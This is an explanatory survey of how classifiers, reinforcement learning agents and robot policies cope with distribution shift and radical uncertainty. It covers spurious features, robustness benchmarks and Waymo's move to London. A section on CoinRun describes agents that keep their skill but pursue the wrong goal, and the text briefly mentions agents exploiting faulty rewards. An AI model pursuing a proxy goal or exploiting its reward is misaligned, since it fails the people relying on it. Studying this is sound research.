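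Memorising wrong labels is harmful because the network can fit them only by using irrelevant details. If someone has labelled a clear image of a collapsed lung "no collapse", for example, the network might use a scratch or the font of the date stamp. The effects of these details mostly cancel out on new images from the same hospital, but when conditions change, many of them can push predictions in the same wrong direction.

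Sanyal and colleagues prove a version of this for classifiers that add up weighted features and choose a class by the sign of the total. Suppose a classifier uses $k$ irrelevant features, with weights between $\tau$ and $M$ in size. The shift moves them by an average of $\gamma$ in the harmful direction, with a spread of $\sigma$. If no positive score exceeds $C$, and $k\tau\gamma$ is larger than $C$, the probability that the shift turns a positive score negative is at least

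$$1 - \exp\left(-\frac{k\,(\tau\gamma - C/k)^2}{2\sigma^2 M^2}\right)$$

Suppose the weights are 0.1, the average shift is 0.25, the spread is 0.5 and the highest score is 1. With 50 irrelevant features, the shift lowers the score by 1.25 on average and changes at least 22 per cent of the positive answers. With 100, it lowers the score by 2.5 on average and changes at least 99 per cent of them.

When some labels are wrong, more training data can lower a classifier's accuracy on shifted data, because the number of wrong labels grows with the dataset. If a fifth of the labels are wrong, 300 examples contain about 60 mistakes and 600 contain about 120, so the classifier uses more irrelevant features to fit them. In a simulation with one useful feature and 299 irrelevant ones, larger training sets raised accuracy on familiar data but lowered it on shifted data. When all the labels were correct,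 both accuracies rose.

The claim about more data is much less secure than the reversal, because Sanyal and colleagues tested it only in this simulation. They also built the shift from the trained classifier, moving each irrelevant feature by 0.25 against the sign of its weight. There is no reason to expect a change of hospital to follow a classifier's weights so exactly. In 299 dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given one, and the usual rising line returned in the simulation as the angle between the shift and the weights approached 90 degrees. Sanyal and colleagues reply that an exact right angle is very unlikely and that slight alignment is enough. It may be enough when the shift is large, but a small shift would do little damage.

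### Whether the benchmarks are badly specified

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that a rising line shows a fault in the benchmark, not that spurious features are harmless. Suppose the second hospital also takes most of its images of collapsed lungs after treatment. A classifier that detects tubes then does well at both hospitals, so relying on tubes raises its score on a test meant to expose that reliance.

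According to an earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, a test is useful only if the link between the spurious feature and the label reverses or becomes much weaker in the shifted data. When this happens, the strong rising line disappears. Salaudeen and colleagues found that most leading benchmarks still showed the line. They suggest looking for events that change the data naturally, such as a pandemic. Stanford HAI also reports their advice not to average results across datasets, since an average can hide the few tests that meet the condition.

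A benchmark with a rising line can still be useful for other purposes. For example, if the new hospital differs from the old one only in its scanner, the line may correctly predict which classifier will do best there. The benchmark is misleading when people use it as evidence that a classifier doesn't depend on spurious features.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues found that models with higher accuracy on familiar data can do better on a shifted dataset as a whole but worse on a subset of it. They trained up to 4,200 models per dataset and used a program to search the shifted data for such a subset. On chest X-rays, the correlation between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on shifted data was 0.86 over all the shifted images and −0.60 on a subset containing 77 per cent of them. The table gives the largest subset they found in each dataset with a correlation below −0.3.

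| Shifted data | Selected examples | Share of the whole |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 55,000 of 71,433 | 77% |
| Online comments, labelled toxic or not | 25,000 of 52,823 | 47% |
| Tumour slides, hospital 5 | 60,000 of 146,722 | 41% |
| Everyday objects (VLCS) | 800 of 2,656 | 30% |
| Tumour slides, hospital 4 | 35,000 of 129,838 | 27% |
| Wildlife cameras | 1,500 of 6,122 | 25% |
| Sketches (PACS) | 250 of 3,929 | 6% |

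A model can do worse on a subset this large and still have higher overall accuracy if it does much better on the remaining images. Suppose a weak model scores 70 per cent on the selected 77 per cent of images and 50 per cent on the rest, while a strong one scores 68 per cent and 80 per cent. The strong model's overall accuracy is 70.8 per cent, and the weak model's is 65.4 per cent.

A program that searches for a falling line might find one by chance, so the researchers selected the images using some of the models and measured the correlation on others. The falling line was weaker but still present when the two sets of models had entirely different designs. The line still rose in randomly chosen subsets. The search found only a small subset for sketches, which suggests that it can't produce a large reversal in every dataset.

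It is less certain that spurious features are the cause. Wrong labels in the test data would produce the same pattern, because a better model more often gives the true answer, which is then marked as an error. Salaudeen and colleagues found almost no correlation in the most frequently misclassified images, but this check only partly addresses the problem. Wrong labels are unlikely to explain a subset as large as the one for X-rays, but they could account for some of the smaller ones. In their first version, the researchers claimed that the rising line is "often" an artefact of combining different kinds of examples. In the published abstract, they claim only that it "can be" one, which fits this evidence better.

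The reversal also did not appear in models that learn from both images and text when the researchers used them without further training. The models' correlations on the selected subsets ranged from 0.62 to 1.00. The researchers warn against concluding from this that newer models avoid spurious features. The models had not trained specifically on either hospital's images, so both sets may have been unfamiliar to them. Alternatively, both sets may have been in their training data, since many of the datasets are public.

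## Measuring how a trained agent holds up in new conditions

An agent can run into unfamiliar data through its own mistakes, even in conditions just like those it trained in. If the delivery robot steers badly, its next camera picture shows a place it might never have reached otherwise. An X-ray classifier doesn't have this problem, because misreading one patient's image doesn't change the next patient's image.

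### How one error leads to others

The standard argument comes from imitation learning, in which a network learns to copy an expert's recorded actions. Suppose people have steered a robot along the middle of the pavement, and the network copies them correctly 999 times in 1,000. The recordings contain few pictures from the edge because the robot rarely went there. If a mistake takes the robot to the edge, the network has had almost no training in steering it back.

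In the worst case, every action after the first mistake is also wrong. If the chance of a mistake in a familiar state is $\epsilon$ and the episode has $T$ steps, the expected number of wrong steps is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl[1-(1-\epsilon)^t\bigr] \le \epsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}$$

The term in brackets is the probability that the first mistake has happened by step $t$, which is at most $\epsilon t$. Adding these bounds over all steps gives an upper limit on the average number of wrong steps, which grows with the square of the episode's length. With $\epsilon = 0.001$, the robot takes 4.9 wrong steps on average in an episode of 100 steps and 18.8 in one of 200. If mistakes had no effect on later steps, the figures would be 0.1 and 0.2.

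Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell published a quadratic bound of this kind in 2010. Real agents often do better because they can recover. If the robot gets back to the middle of the pavement after five wrong steps, it averages only about 0.5 wrong steps per 100, and the total grows in proportion to the episode's length. One way to teach recovery is to let the network steer and have the expert supply the right action for the places where the robot ends up.

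A reinforcement learning agent practises in the states that its own actions lead to, so it usually learns to recover from ordinary mistakes under the training conditions. When a robot that has never trained on ice starts to skid, it may reach an angle and speed it has never experienced, which may lead to further mistakes. Checking an agent's actions on one recorded picture at a time would miss how one mistake leads to another, so a proper test has to let the agent act for whole episodes.

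### Unseen levels and growing disturbances

The simplest measure is the generalisation gap, the average return on training levels minus the average return on unseen ones. Much of this research uses Procgen, a set of 16 video games whose levels a program generates. Kirk and colleagues describe the standard procedure as training on 200 fixed levels of a game and testing on the full range.

A small gap between training and test returns can be misleading. An agent that scores 9 on the training levels and 6 on unseen ones has a gap of 3, while an agent that scores 4 on both has no gap but does worse on the unseen levels. Kirk and colleagues point out that an agent acting at random would also have a gap of zero, and that test levels from a different source may be easier. They recommend reporting the gap alongside the test return.

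Procgen's training and test levels normally come from the same generator, so a small gap between training and test scores suggests that the agent hasn't just memorised its 200 training levels, but doesn't show that it can cope with changed conditions. Researchers also can't tell from a level's identifying number what makes that level different, so it is hard to find out why an agent fails there. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend combining generated levels with features that researchers can control, such as the camera angle.

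When researchers can control a disturbance, they can increase it in stages and plot the return at each stage. Glossop (2022) did this in *Benchmarking Robustness of Reinforcement Learning Approaches using safe-control-gym* for four learning methods on a simulated cart that has to balance a pole. Under a sudden, lasting push on the cart, PPO's score held up until the force exceeded 5 newtons, while the other methods' scores fell at much smaller forces.

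The curves are misleading at high forces, where soft actor-critic seemed slightly better than the other methods because it dropped the pole sooner. Glossop averaged the score over the length of each run, and a run ended when the pole fell, so failing quickly improved the result. It would be safer to count the steps remaining after a fall as failures, or to report how many runs last the full 250 steps.

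Glossop also found that adding random noise during training rarely helped, even when the test was noisy. The study covered only one simple task and started every test from the same position, so the result may not hold for other robots.

Researchers can plot an agent's performance against the strength of a chosen disturbance, but the agent may have encountered that disturbance in training. They therefore also test agents on disturbances held out of training, such as rain and glare for an agent trained only in fog.

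### Averages and bad episodes

A worst-case score is the lowest average return over a stated set of conditions $E$:

$$\min_{e \in E} \mathbb{E}[G \mid e]$$

A worst-case score is hard to interpret without knowing which set of conditions it covers. A robot's worst-case return might be 70 on dry and wet pavements, but 10 once the set includes ice. The true worst case may also be lower than the lowest score researchers find, as with attacks on sensor readings.

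Tail measures instead average the worst episodes. The mean of the worst share $\alpha$ of returns is the conditional value at risk (CVaR):

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \mathbb{E}[G \mid G \le q_\alpha]$$

Here $q_\alpha$ is the return that separates the worst share $\alpha$ of episodes from the rest. The following table uses invented returns for two robots, with $\alpha$ = 0.1. The interquartile mean averages the middle half of the returns. With ten episodes, we can leave out the two lowest and two highest.

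| Invented figures | Returns from ten episodes, in order | Mean | Interquartile mean | Worst-tenth mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot A | 5, 78, 79, 79, 80, 80, 81, 81, 83, 84 | 73 | 80 | 5 |
| Robot B | 60, 65, 70, 70, 75, 75, 80, 80, 90, 95 | 76 | 75 | 60 |

B has the higher mean and a much better worst episode, but A has the higher interquartile mean because that measure excludes A's failure. Researchers often use the interquartile mean to compare learning methods across many games and training runs, where a single outlier could otherwise determine the ranking. For a delivery robot, the outlier may be a fall into a canal, so its makers should look at the worst episodes.

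Ten episodes are too few for that. If A fails once in every ten episodes on average, it has a 35 per cent chance of getting through ten without a failure. A would then probably beat B on all three measures.

### Few training runs and tuned tests

Testing a trained policy on more episodes gives a more precise measure of that policy, but comparing learning methods also requires training with each method several times, because runs of the same method produce different policies. Suppose the scores of policies trained by the same method have a standard deviation of 15 points. The average of five training runs then has a standard error of 6.7 points, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of 9.5 points. The average scores of two equally good methods would differ by at least 10 points in nearly 30% of comparisons.

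Tuning an agent's settings on the test disturbances makes the results less reliable. If a team tries 20 equally good settings, trains five policies with each and reports the best average, that average will be about 12.5 points too high through luck. The team has also picked settings that suit those disturbances, so the test no longer measures how the agent copes with new ones. To avoid both problems, the team can choose the settings on one group of disturbances, then train new policies and report their results on another group.

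### The coin at the end of the level

An agent can score badly because it has lost its skill or because it uses that skill for the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated the difference with CoinRun, a Procgen game. The agent starts at the left of a level, has to avoid enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin.

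The researchers trained agents with PPO on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. They then moved the coin to random reachable places. The agents still crossed the levels competently, but generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end.

The CoinRun reward was correct throughout, but during training the agents earned the same reward for going right as for going to the coin. The X-ray classifier that looks for chest tubes has a similar problem. An agent that exploits a faulty reward gets a high score for bad behaviour, whereas the CoinRun agents got a low score on the reward they had trained on.

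A success rate alone can hide an agent's failure to pursue the intended goal. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels with the coin at the right got the coin in 59.13 per cent of test levels where it had been moved. A baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent, because an agent can collect a coin just by passing through its position. The trained agent didn't seek out the coin and kept moving to the right, past it.

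Langosco and colleagues also tested whether the agents were heading for the end wall or just going right. They made the wall permeable, and in all 114 cases where the agent reached it, the agent went through and kept moving right. But the critic, the part of the agent that estimates values and guides the policy's training, gave its highest estimates near the wall. Its estimates were about the same with or without a visible coin.

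Varying the training levels greatly reduced the problem, even when the coin was placed at random in just 2 per cent of them. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents learned to find coins anywhere in a level after training with coins spread over its rightmost fifth. The amount of variation needed depends on the game. In a maze where the goal was a piece of cheese near the top right corner, Langosco and colleagues' agents kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese's possible positions covered quite a large area. Designers also have to think of a feature before they can vary it.

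To separate the two failures formally, the researchers compare two explanations of the agent's path $\tau$:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R) \qquad\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

The term $p_{\text{agt}}$ averages over possible goals $R$, and $p_{\text{dev}}$ averages over fixed rules $d$ that have no goal, with $\eta$ as the prior weights. An agent counts as pursuing the wrong goal if its return is low and $p_{\text{agt}}$ is higher than $p_{\text{dev}}$. In a small grid, this method gave a 99.99 per cent probability that an agent walking to the goal's old position was pursuing a goal, and about 7 per cent for an agent that got stuck.

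The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, and choosing sensible prior weights for the goals is hard. In CoinRun, it is enough to count separately how often the agent dies or gets stuck and how often it reaches the end without the coin.

### Robust-Gymnasium

Until recently, most researchers tested robust agents on their own small selections of tasks. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) collects more than 60 simulated tasks, mainly in robotics, in a common framework. The framework can disturb the agent's observations, rewards or actions, or the environment itself, for example by changing the length of a robot's torso from 0.3 to 0.5. The disturbances can be random or chosen to do harm, and can occur at every step or only occasionally.

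The researchers evaluated agents with the disturbance present either in both training and testing or only in testing. On HalfCheetah, they added random errors with standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.15 to the observations or the actions. PPO's returns fell as the errors grew, particularly when the agent hadn't trained with them. In another test, a language model chose false observations for a four-legged robot, and these harmed the robot's performance more than random errors from the same range.

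These experiments cover only a few of the 60 tasks, so they don't show how methods rank across the whole collection. Gu and colleagues mostly report average returns and mention CVaR and worst-case scores only as alternatives. Several comparisons between specialised robust methods also use the same disturbances in training and testing, so they don't test how those methods handle new ones.

### Robot arms in altered kitchens

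LIBERO is a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as putting a bowl on a plate. Many of the policies tested on it are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. They learn mainly by imitating demonstrations, so the compounding-error argument applies to them directly.

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) altered the tasks in seven ways and tested ten policies. The table shows the success rates of four of these policies, in per cent. RIPT-VLA adds a stage of reinforcement learning.

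| Policy | Original tasks | Camera moved | Arm starts in another pose | Instruction reworded | Lighting changed | Background changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 85.8 | 92.4 |
| RIPT-VLA | 97.5 | 58.3 | 36.7 | 80.1 | 87.9 | 90.4 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 79.6 | 78.5 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 71.8 | 59.1 | 80.0 |

Across all ten policies, moving the camera lowered success by an average of 62 points, changing the arm's starting pose lowered it by 60, and rewording the instruction lowered it by only 25. OpenVLA-OFT's apparent robustness to rewording came largely from ignoring the instruction. When Fei and colleagues removed the instruction altogether, the policy's success on one group of tasks hardly changed. When they changed the instruction to name a different target object, for example tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success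 fell almost to zero, and the arm still tended to carry out the original task. As in CoinRun, the policy had kept its skill but applied it to the wrong goal.

Newer policies score much higher. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 96.2 per cent success when the arm starts in another pose and 91.2 per cent with reworded instructions, although changed viewpoints and large rearrangements of objects remain difficult. *RoboSeed* (2026) tested a policy that succeeded in 96.75 per cent of ordinary LIBERO episodes and, without further training, in 80.03 per cent of 10,030 altered versions. Some of this progress may come from designing policies for these now-familiar alterations, so tests with other disturbances are useful.

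*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven policies under 22 disturbances, including splashes on the lens, noisy joint readings and delayed commands. Each disturbance was applied at three strengths, and each policy was tested in 13,200 disturbed episodes. Success rates were between 79 and 97 per cent without disturbances and between 40 and 63 per cent with them. The ranking also changed, with AVA-VLA doing slightly better than CogACT on undisturbed tasks (95 against 94 per cent) but worse on disturbed ones (50 against 58 per cent).

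The average does not show the different ways policies fail. At three increasing strengths of motion blur, the policy OpenVLA-OFT kept 60.5, 28.6 and 2.2 per cent of its undisturbed success rate, while another policy, TBD-VLA, kept about 68 per cent at all three. When one irrelevant clause was added to the instruction, OpenVLA-OFT kept only 0.5 per cent of its undisturbed success rate, but five other policies kept between 60 and 73 per cent.

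Some of the losses are surprisingly large for such mild disturbances. Even the least harmful of the 22 left the policies with 78 per cent of their usual success on average. Episodes end after 220 steps, so an arm that is merely slower may count as failing. Running the disturbance software at zero strength would show whether the test setup itself lowers the scores.

Chen and colleagues evaluated released policies instead of training several copies of each, so even their many episodes don't show how much the results vary between training runs. They also applied only one disturbance at a time, whereas a robot outdoors may face glare and delayed commands together.

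### Weather that changes during an episode

Most image tests keep the same disturbance for a whole episode. *Agent-Centric Observation Adaptation for Robust Visual Control under Dynamic Perturbations* (Fang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) instead switches between rain, snow, haze, motion blur, sensor noise, low light and image compression. At each step, the current disturbance continues with probability 0.8, so it lasts five steps on average.

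DreamerV3, an agent that learns a world model, achieved an average return of 769 across eight simulated control tasks with clean images, 594 with one disturbance per episode and 562 with switching disturbances. Switching did some additional harm, but most of the loss occurred without it. The losses varied widely between tasks. Under switching disturbances, the return fell only from 974 to 915 for a walker, but from 749 to 13 for a cheetah.

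The researchers then trained a network to repair the images and remove the background before they reached the agent. This raised the average return under switching disturbances to 730, which recovers

$$\frac{730-562}{769-562} \approx 81\%$$

of the loss. The repair network had trained on the same seven disturbances, so this result doesn't show that it can handle unfamiliar ones. A separate test with six new families of disturbance is more informative. The agent kept 70 to 97 per cent of its clean return, depending on the family. The comparison used one trained policy per task, so it also leaves out differences between training runs.

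Fang and colleagues also tried the method on a real robot arm controlled by a vision-language-action policy. With artificial motion blur, the arm completed 3 of 40 trials without repair and 35 of 40 with it. In a dimmed room with added sensor noise, it completed none without repair and 33 with it. These gains are far too large to be due to chance, but they come from two simple tasks and from conditions in which the unrepaired policy almost always failed. When the researchers switched between artificial disturbances on the arm, the policy succeeded in at least 8 of 10 trials even without repair. The main simulated test therefore doesn't predict how much the real robot needs the repair network.

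### Mice and agents in the same landscape

An agent's score is easier to interpret if an animal has done the same task. In *Mouse vs. AI*, Schneider, Canzano and colleagues (2025) set up a competition in which agents search for a target in a virtual landscape that real mice have also explored. Entrants could train their agents with only one example of a visual disturbance, fog. The organisers then tested the agents on other realistic disturbances they had held back.

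*Navigating Simply, Aligning Deeply* (Pham and Dao, 2026) describes the winning entry, a small network with only two convolutional layers that scored 95.4 per cent. The competition also ranked networks by how well their internal features predicted recordings from more than 19,000 neurons in the visual cortex of mice. The same team did best on that measure with a much deeper network of 16 convolutional layers, rather than the small one it had found most robust.

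Whether the agent's score of 95.4 per cent makes it more robust than a mouse depends on how well the mice did under the same disturbances. The agent and the mice also differ in experience, since a mouse has seen changing light and partly hidden objects all its life. The competition's disturbances affect only what the agent sees, so a high score doesn't show how it would cope with slippery ground or delayed controls.

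## When the possibilities cannot be listed

Under radical uncertainty, an agent may face a disturbance that nobody has thought of. In a robustness contest, the organisers can hide a disturbance from the agents, but they know what it is. The delivery robot's makers may have prepared it for ice, glare and blocked pavements, and it may still meet something they did not anticipate.

The economists John Kay and Mervyn King popularised the term "radical uncertainty" in their 2020 book *Radical Uncertainty*. They call uncertainty radical when people can neither look up the answer nor describe the outcomes with a known probability distribution. This includes cases where the list of possible outcomes is incomplete, as well as Knightian uncertainty, where only the probabilities are missing. CRUISSE Network's *Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (2018), which uses the term as Kay and King do, separates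 doubts about the model, about the data, and about whether the future will bring something nobody has imagined. Only the last matches the narrower definition of radical uncertainty as an incomplete list.

### Why a prior leaves it out

Suppose the robot's makers list two possibilities for the pavement ahead, clear and blocked. Any prior divides all the probability between these two, so the expected reward has no term for a third possibility. Using a set of priors still leaves it out, because every prior in the set covers only the same two possibilities.

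The makers could add an entry called "something else". Suppose they give it a probability of 2 per cent and an unknown reward $x$, and rolling forward is otherwise worth 4. Its value is then

$$0.98 \times 4 + 0.02x = 3.92 + 0.02x$$

If waiting is worth 3.5, the robot should roll when $x$ is above −21 and wait when it is below. But nobody can estimate $x$ without some idea of what the "something else" is. Assuming the worst doesn't help either, because an unforeseen disaster could also happen while the robot waits, which gives both actions the same worst case.

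The economist Milton Friedman rejected Knight's distinction, arguing that we can treat people as if they gave every conceivable event a probability. In *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning*, Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) reply by asking how a caveman could have estimated the year someone would invent the graphics processor. They also quote Kay and King: "To identify a probability of inventing the wheel is to invent the wheel." This is slightly overstated, because someone could have guessed the chance that people would find an easier way to move heavy loads. But that guess would have been as vague as "something else", and would not have helped anyone decide where to build a road.

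The problem remains even when the robot's input comes from a camera. Every image the camera can produce could be put on a very long list, but the list wouldn't include what each image means for the robot. The network returns action probabilities for all of these images, but Lehman and colleagues point out that there is no theoretical reason to expect sensible outputs far from the training data.

### The argument from an open world

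Lehman and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning largely ignores the unforeseen. They call it "Knightian uncertainty", but they mean unknown unknowns, or radical uncertainty. An agent is robust to it if it can succeed, or at least fail gracefully, in situations that nobody could have predicted. Their argument has five steps:

1. Agents in the real world will meet unforeseen situations, because billions of people keep creating new products, habits and ways to break things.
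2. The standard theory of reinforcement learning assumes that an agent will work in the conditions it trained in.
3. Extensions of the theory relax this assumption, but a researcher still has to specify how conditions may vary.
4. Training therefore gives the agent no reason to prepare for anything else, and may reward it for relying on the specification.
5. The ability of neural networks to generalise is not enough to fill the gap.

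They conclude that researchers should work on the unforeseen directly instead of expecting robustness to appear as a by-product.

Few people would dispute the claim about the world, and the description of the standard theory is fair. Lehman and colleagues find other simplifications in the theory. Discounting makes an agent give almost no weight to the distant consequences of its actions. Training also treats episodes as separate, so a robot may learn to finish each delivery slightly faster in a way that wears out its motors.

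Meta-learning trains an agent on many tasks so that it picks up new ones quickly, but the agent never has to solve a new kind of task. The best strategy under such training is to work out which familiar kind of task it faces and then apply a solution learned earlier.

Lehman and colleagues use aircraft fuel to show how optimisation can do harm. Carrying only enough to reach the destination is slightly cheaper on a normal day, so an optimiser that knows only normal days will remove the reserve. They support this part of their argument with examples, including the mortgage crisis of 2007, but do not measure how often training makes agents more fragile.

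The argument depends most on its last step. Suppose an agent has learned to tell edible mushrooms from deadly ones by cap size and thickness, and it finds an unknown species whose measurements fall among those of the edible ones. A network would probably classify the mushroom as edible, but a sensible forager would leave it alone. Lehman and colleagues accept that large networks trained on very broad data handle many situations well, and they call the failures of current models a moving target.

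We can't tell from the theory how far this will go, because a skill can arise even if training doesn't require it. An example from the paper is that people from the United States manage to drive in Britain, although evolution never selected anyone for driving on the left.

### Evolution's survivors

Lehman and colleagues contrast reinforcement learning with evolution, which produces robust organisms without any theory of risk. In the late 1980s, for example, zebra mussels travelled from Europe to the Great Lakes in ships' ballast tanks. Although they had not evolved for that environment, they outcompeted native species and clogged water pipes.

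The researchers attribute this robustness to four features of evolution. Lineages have to persist for very long periods with no fixed end. Evolution keeps producing different ways of living, each in effect a bet on the future. Each new adaptation creates unforeseen problems for other species. And evolution can change every part of an organism, including how it learns. They call evolution's approach "diversify-and-filter" and the usual approach in machine learning "anticipate-and-train".

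An obvious objection is that we see only the survivors. Suppose 1,000 lineages each have a 50 per cent chance of surviving any disaster, purely by luck. After ten disasters, about one is left, and its chance of surviving the next is still 50 per cent.

Now suppose that half of the 1,000 lineages have some lasting trait that raises their chance of surviving each disaster to 90 per cent. After ten disasters, about 174 of these remain, and probably at most one of the others. Filtering does select for robustness in this case, so the objection doesn't defeat the argument. But the trait will protect the survivors only if the next disaster is similar enough to the earlier ones. Lehman and colleagues acknowledge that no lineage is safe, and mention that trilobites flourished for more than 200 million years before they died out.

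Evolution's record is also mainly evidence that some lineages will survive, but a robot's makers need to know whether their particular robot will survive. They can't send out 1,000 designs and accept the loss of 825. They could filter designs in a simulator, but somebody would have to decide what can happen in it.

### An American car in Britain

In January 2025, Lehman and colleagues called it "exceedingly ambitious" to expect a car trained only in the United States to drive in Britain without further training. The American robotaxi company Waymo has not attempted this. In April 2026, it announced that its cars had begun driving themselves in London with specialists behind the wheel (Waymo, 2026). By then, local drivers had covered tens of thousands of miles there, and Waymo had used this experience to train its system in a simulated London.

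Waymo had hoped to open a full service by September 2026. In November it still lacked a permit, and Auto Express' *Waymo takes autonomous taxis off US motorways* gave 2027 as the expected launch date. Because the permit was missing, the delay is poor evidence about how well the cars drive. London's first robotaxis, which started in September with a person ready to intervene, use technology from the British company Wayve (Associated Press' *Robotaxi service debuts on London's busy streets* (2026)), so they do not test American training.

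Wayve's model needed a little extra training to move from Britain to the United States. According to Autonomous Vehicle International, the company found that the model approached its British standard of driving there after training on 500 hours of American data, collected over eight weeks.

Wayve later made the stronger claim, in *Driving the World, Sight Unseen* (2025), that one model had driven in 90 cities in 90 days without retraining. Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, an investor in Wayve, puts the total at more than 500 cities in Europe, North America and Japan. The model was not tuned for individual cities, but it had trained on data from over 70 countries. Many of the cities were therefore new to it, but their countries' road rules may not have been. The number of cities also doesn't measure how often a person had to take over.

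These results weaken the argument that a researcher has to specify every variation. A researcher does have to specify a simulator's settings, but recordings from 70 countries contain many events that no engineer listed. Varied training can therefore prepare a car for events its makers never thought of, as long as the recordings include something similar.

Driving in Britain is a weak example of radical uncertainty. Eastern Eye reports that Waymo has been training its cars to handle zebra crossings, which have flashing yellow beacons and where drivers and pedestrians often rely on eye contact. An engineer could learn about these crossings before shipping a car.

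Waymo's failures at home also happened in conditions people could have listed. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* describes cars that entered flooded streets, passed stopped school buses and drove into roadworks. Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June 2026 over the roadworks problem, but in November three cars entered another closed construction area, and California barred the company from its freeways. So adding a known danger to the list doesn't ensure that a car will handle it. Waymo still claims a far lower rate of serious crashes than human drivers, but that average mostly reflects ordinary driving.

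### A list of states that grows

*When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) models an agent that starts with an incomplete list of states. The paper's example is a spacecraft that knows only its home planet. If an action takes the spacecraft somewhere else, it has no value estimate for the new state and so no basis for choosing its next action.

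Their solution is to use the average of the known states. If $\mathcal{S}_t$ is the set of states that the agent knows after $t$ episodes, the starting estimate for action $a$ in a new state is

$$Q_{\text{new}}(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}_t|} \sum_{s \in \mathcal{S}_t} Q(s, a)$$

Suppose the delivery robot has three states on its list, with values of 6, 2 and 1 for rolling and 3, 5 and 4 for waiting. The averages are 3 for rolling and 4 for waiting, so the robot waits when it enters a new state. After the episode, it adds that state to the list with the averages as initial values, which it then updates with a form of Q-learning.

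In known states, the agent chooses the action with the highest upper limit on its value, rather than the highest best estimate. An action it has rarely tried has a high limit, so the agent tries it, and experience lowers the limit. If a limit is below the true value, the agent may give up on a good action too early.

The average limit of the known states is therefore a safe starting value for a new state only if that state isn't unusually good. Suppose the known states are worth 6 on average and their limits average 8. A starting value of 8 is high enough for a new state worth 5 but not for one worth 20. Zhu and colleagues rule out the second case by assuming that, with high probability, no unknown state is worth more than the average known one. They call this the "homeland condition".

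An agent could manage without this condition. If episodes have $H$ steps and each reward is at most 1, no state can be worth more than $H$, so the agent could assign the value $H$ to each new state on the first visit. An ordinary table starts every state at $H$ and leaves it there until the first visit, so the agent would learn almost exactly as if it had the full list from the beginning.

### What the regret bound requires

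Zhu and colleagues prove a bound on the agent's total regret, or lost reward, over $T$ episodes. For $S$ states and $A$ actions, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the regret is at most

$$\sqrt{H^3 S A T} + H^4 S A + H^2 S \sqrt{T}$$

As $T$ grows, the average loss per episode falls towards zero, roughly halving each time the number of episodes quadruples. The first two terms are the same as for the method this one builds on, which knows all the states in advance. The last term accounts for the extra loss from not knowing them.

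The researchers describe the bound as comparable with the best existing ones, but the extra term exceeds the first whenever $H > A/S$. A robot with 100 states and episodes of 50 steps would need at least 5,000 actions to avoid this. With 10 actions, the extra term is about 22 times the first. The middle term makes the bound uninformative for a long time, as it does for the original method. In this example, the middle term exceeds the largest possible loss until the robot has completed about 125 million episodes.

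The proof also assumes that any action in any state can lead to any other state in a single step. With 10,000 episodes of 50 steps and a 5 per cent allowance for failure, each state must have at least a 0.08 per cent chance of being reached at every step. Any given state then has about a 98 per cent chance of appearing within the first 100 episodes. The assumption fails for a spacecraft, which can't jump from its home planet to anywhere in the universe, and it would also fail if an event happened only once in ten years.

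The unknown in this model is radical only for the agent. The researchers fix the full set of states in advance, and the formula for the agent's exploration bonus even includes their number. The actions never change, so a new state can't offer a new kind of action, such as opening a gate. The agent also recognises at once that a state is new, whereas a robot with a camera may mistake a frozen canal for pavement.

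The homeland condition limits only how good a new state can be. The agent still assigns a deadly state the average value until it has tried it. This is acceptable if every episode starts afresh, but not for a robot that can drown. The model is a useful account of learning in a large, fixed world that the agent has barely explored, but it doesn't cover a world in which people invent new things.

### Games without instructions

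Lehman and colleagues regard a task that is poorly represented in the training data as an unknown unknown for the model. They use this to explain why language models long struggled with ARC, a set of puzzles designed to require new skills. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with games whose rules the player must discover.

People can solve all the games. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reported that the best frontier model scored 0.50 per cent, as rescored in April. In September, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reported that Astra had scored 62.7 per cent on the standard setup, which allows like-for-like comparison. Astra scored 99.9 per cent on another setup, which used OpenAI's tools for managing its context.

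This is strong evidence that current models can learn unfamiliar rules as they go. The score in March was not a lasting limit, since models passed it within six months. By Lehman and colleagues' standard, the models have become much better at handling one kind of unknown.

However, this kind of unfamiliarity has helpful limits. The games share a format and a small set of controls, and each has a solution. Once the benchmark was public, developers also knew what sort of test to prepare for, even if they hadn't seen the games. Most importantly, a player can press a button to see what it does. A robot can't safely learn about a frozen canal this way, and nobody tells it when the rules have changed. The scores are therefore weak evidence of whether a model would notice that familiar rules had stopped applying, or act well when it couldn't recover from a mistake.

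### Preparing for what nobody foresaw

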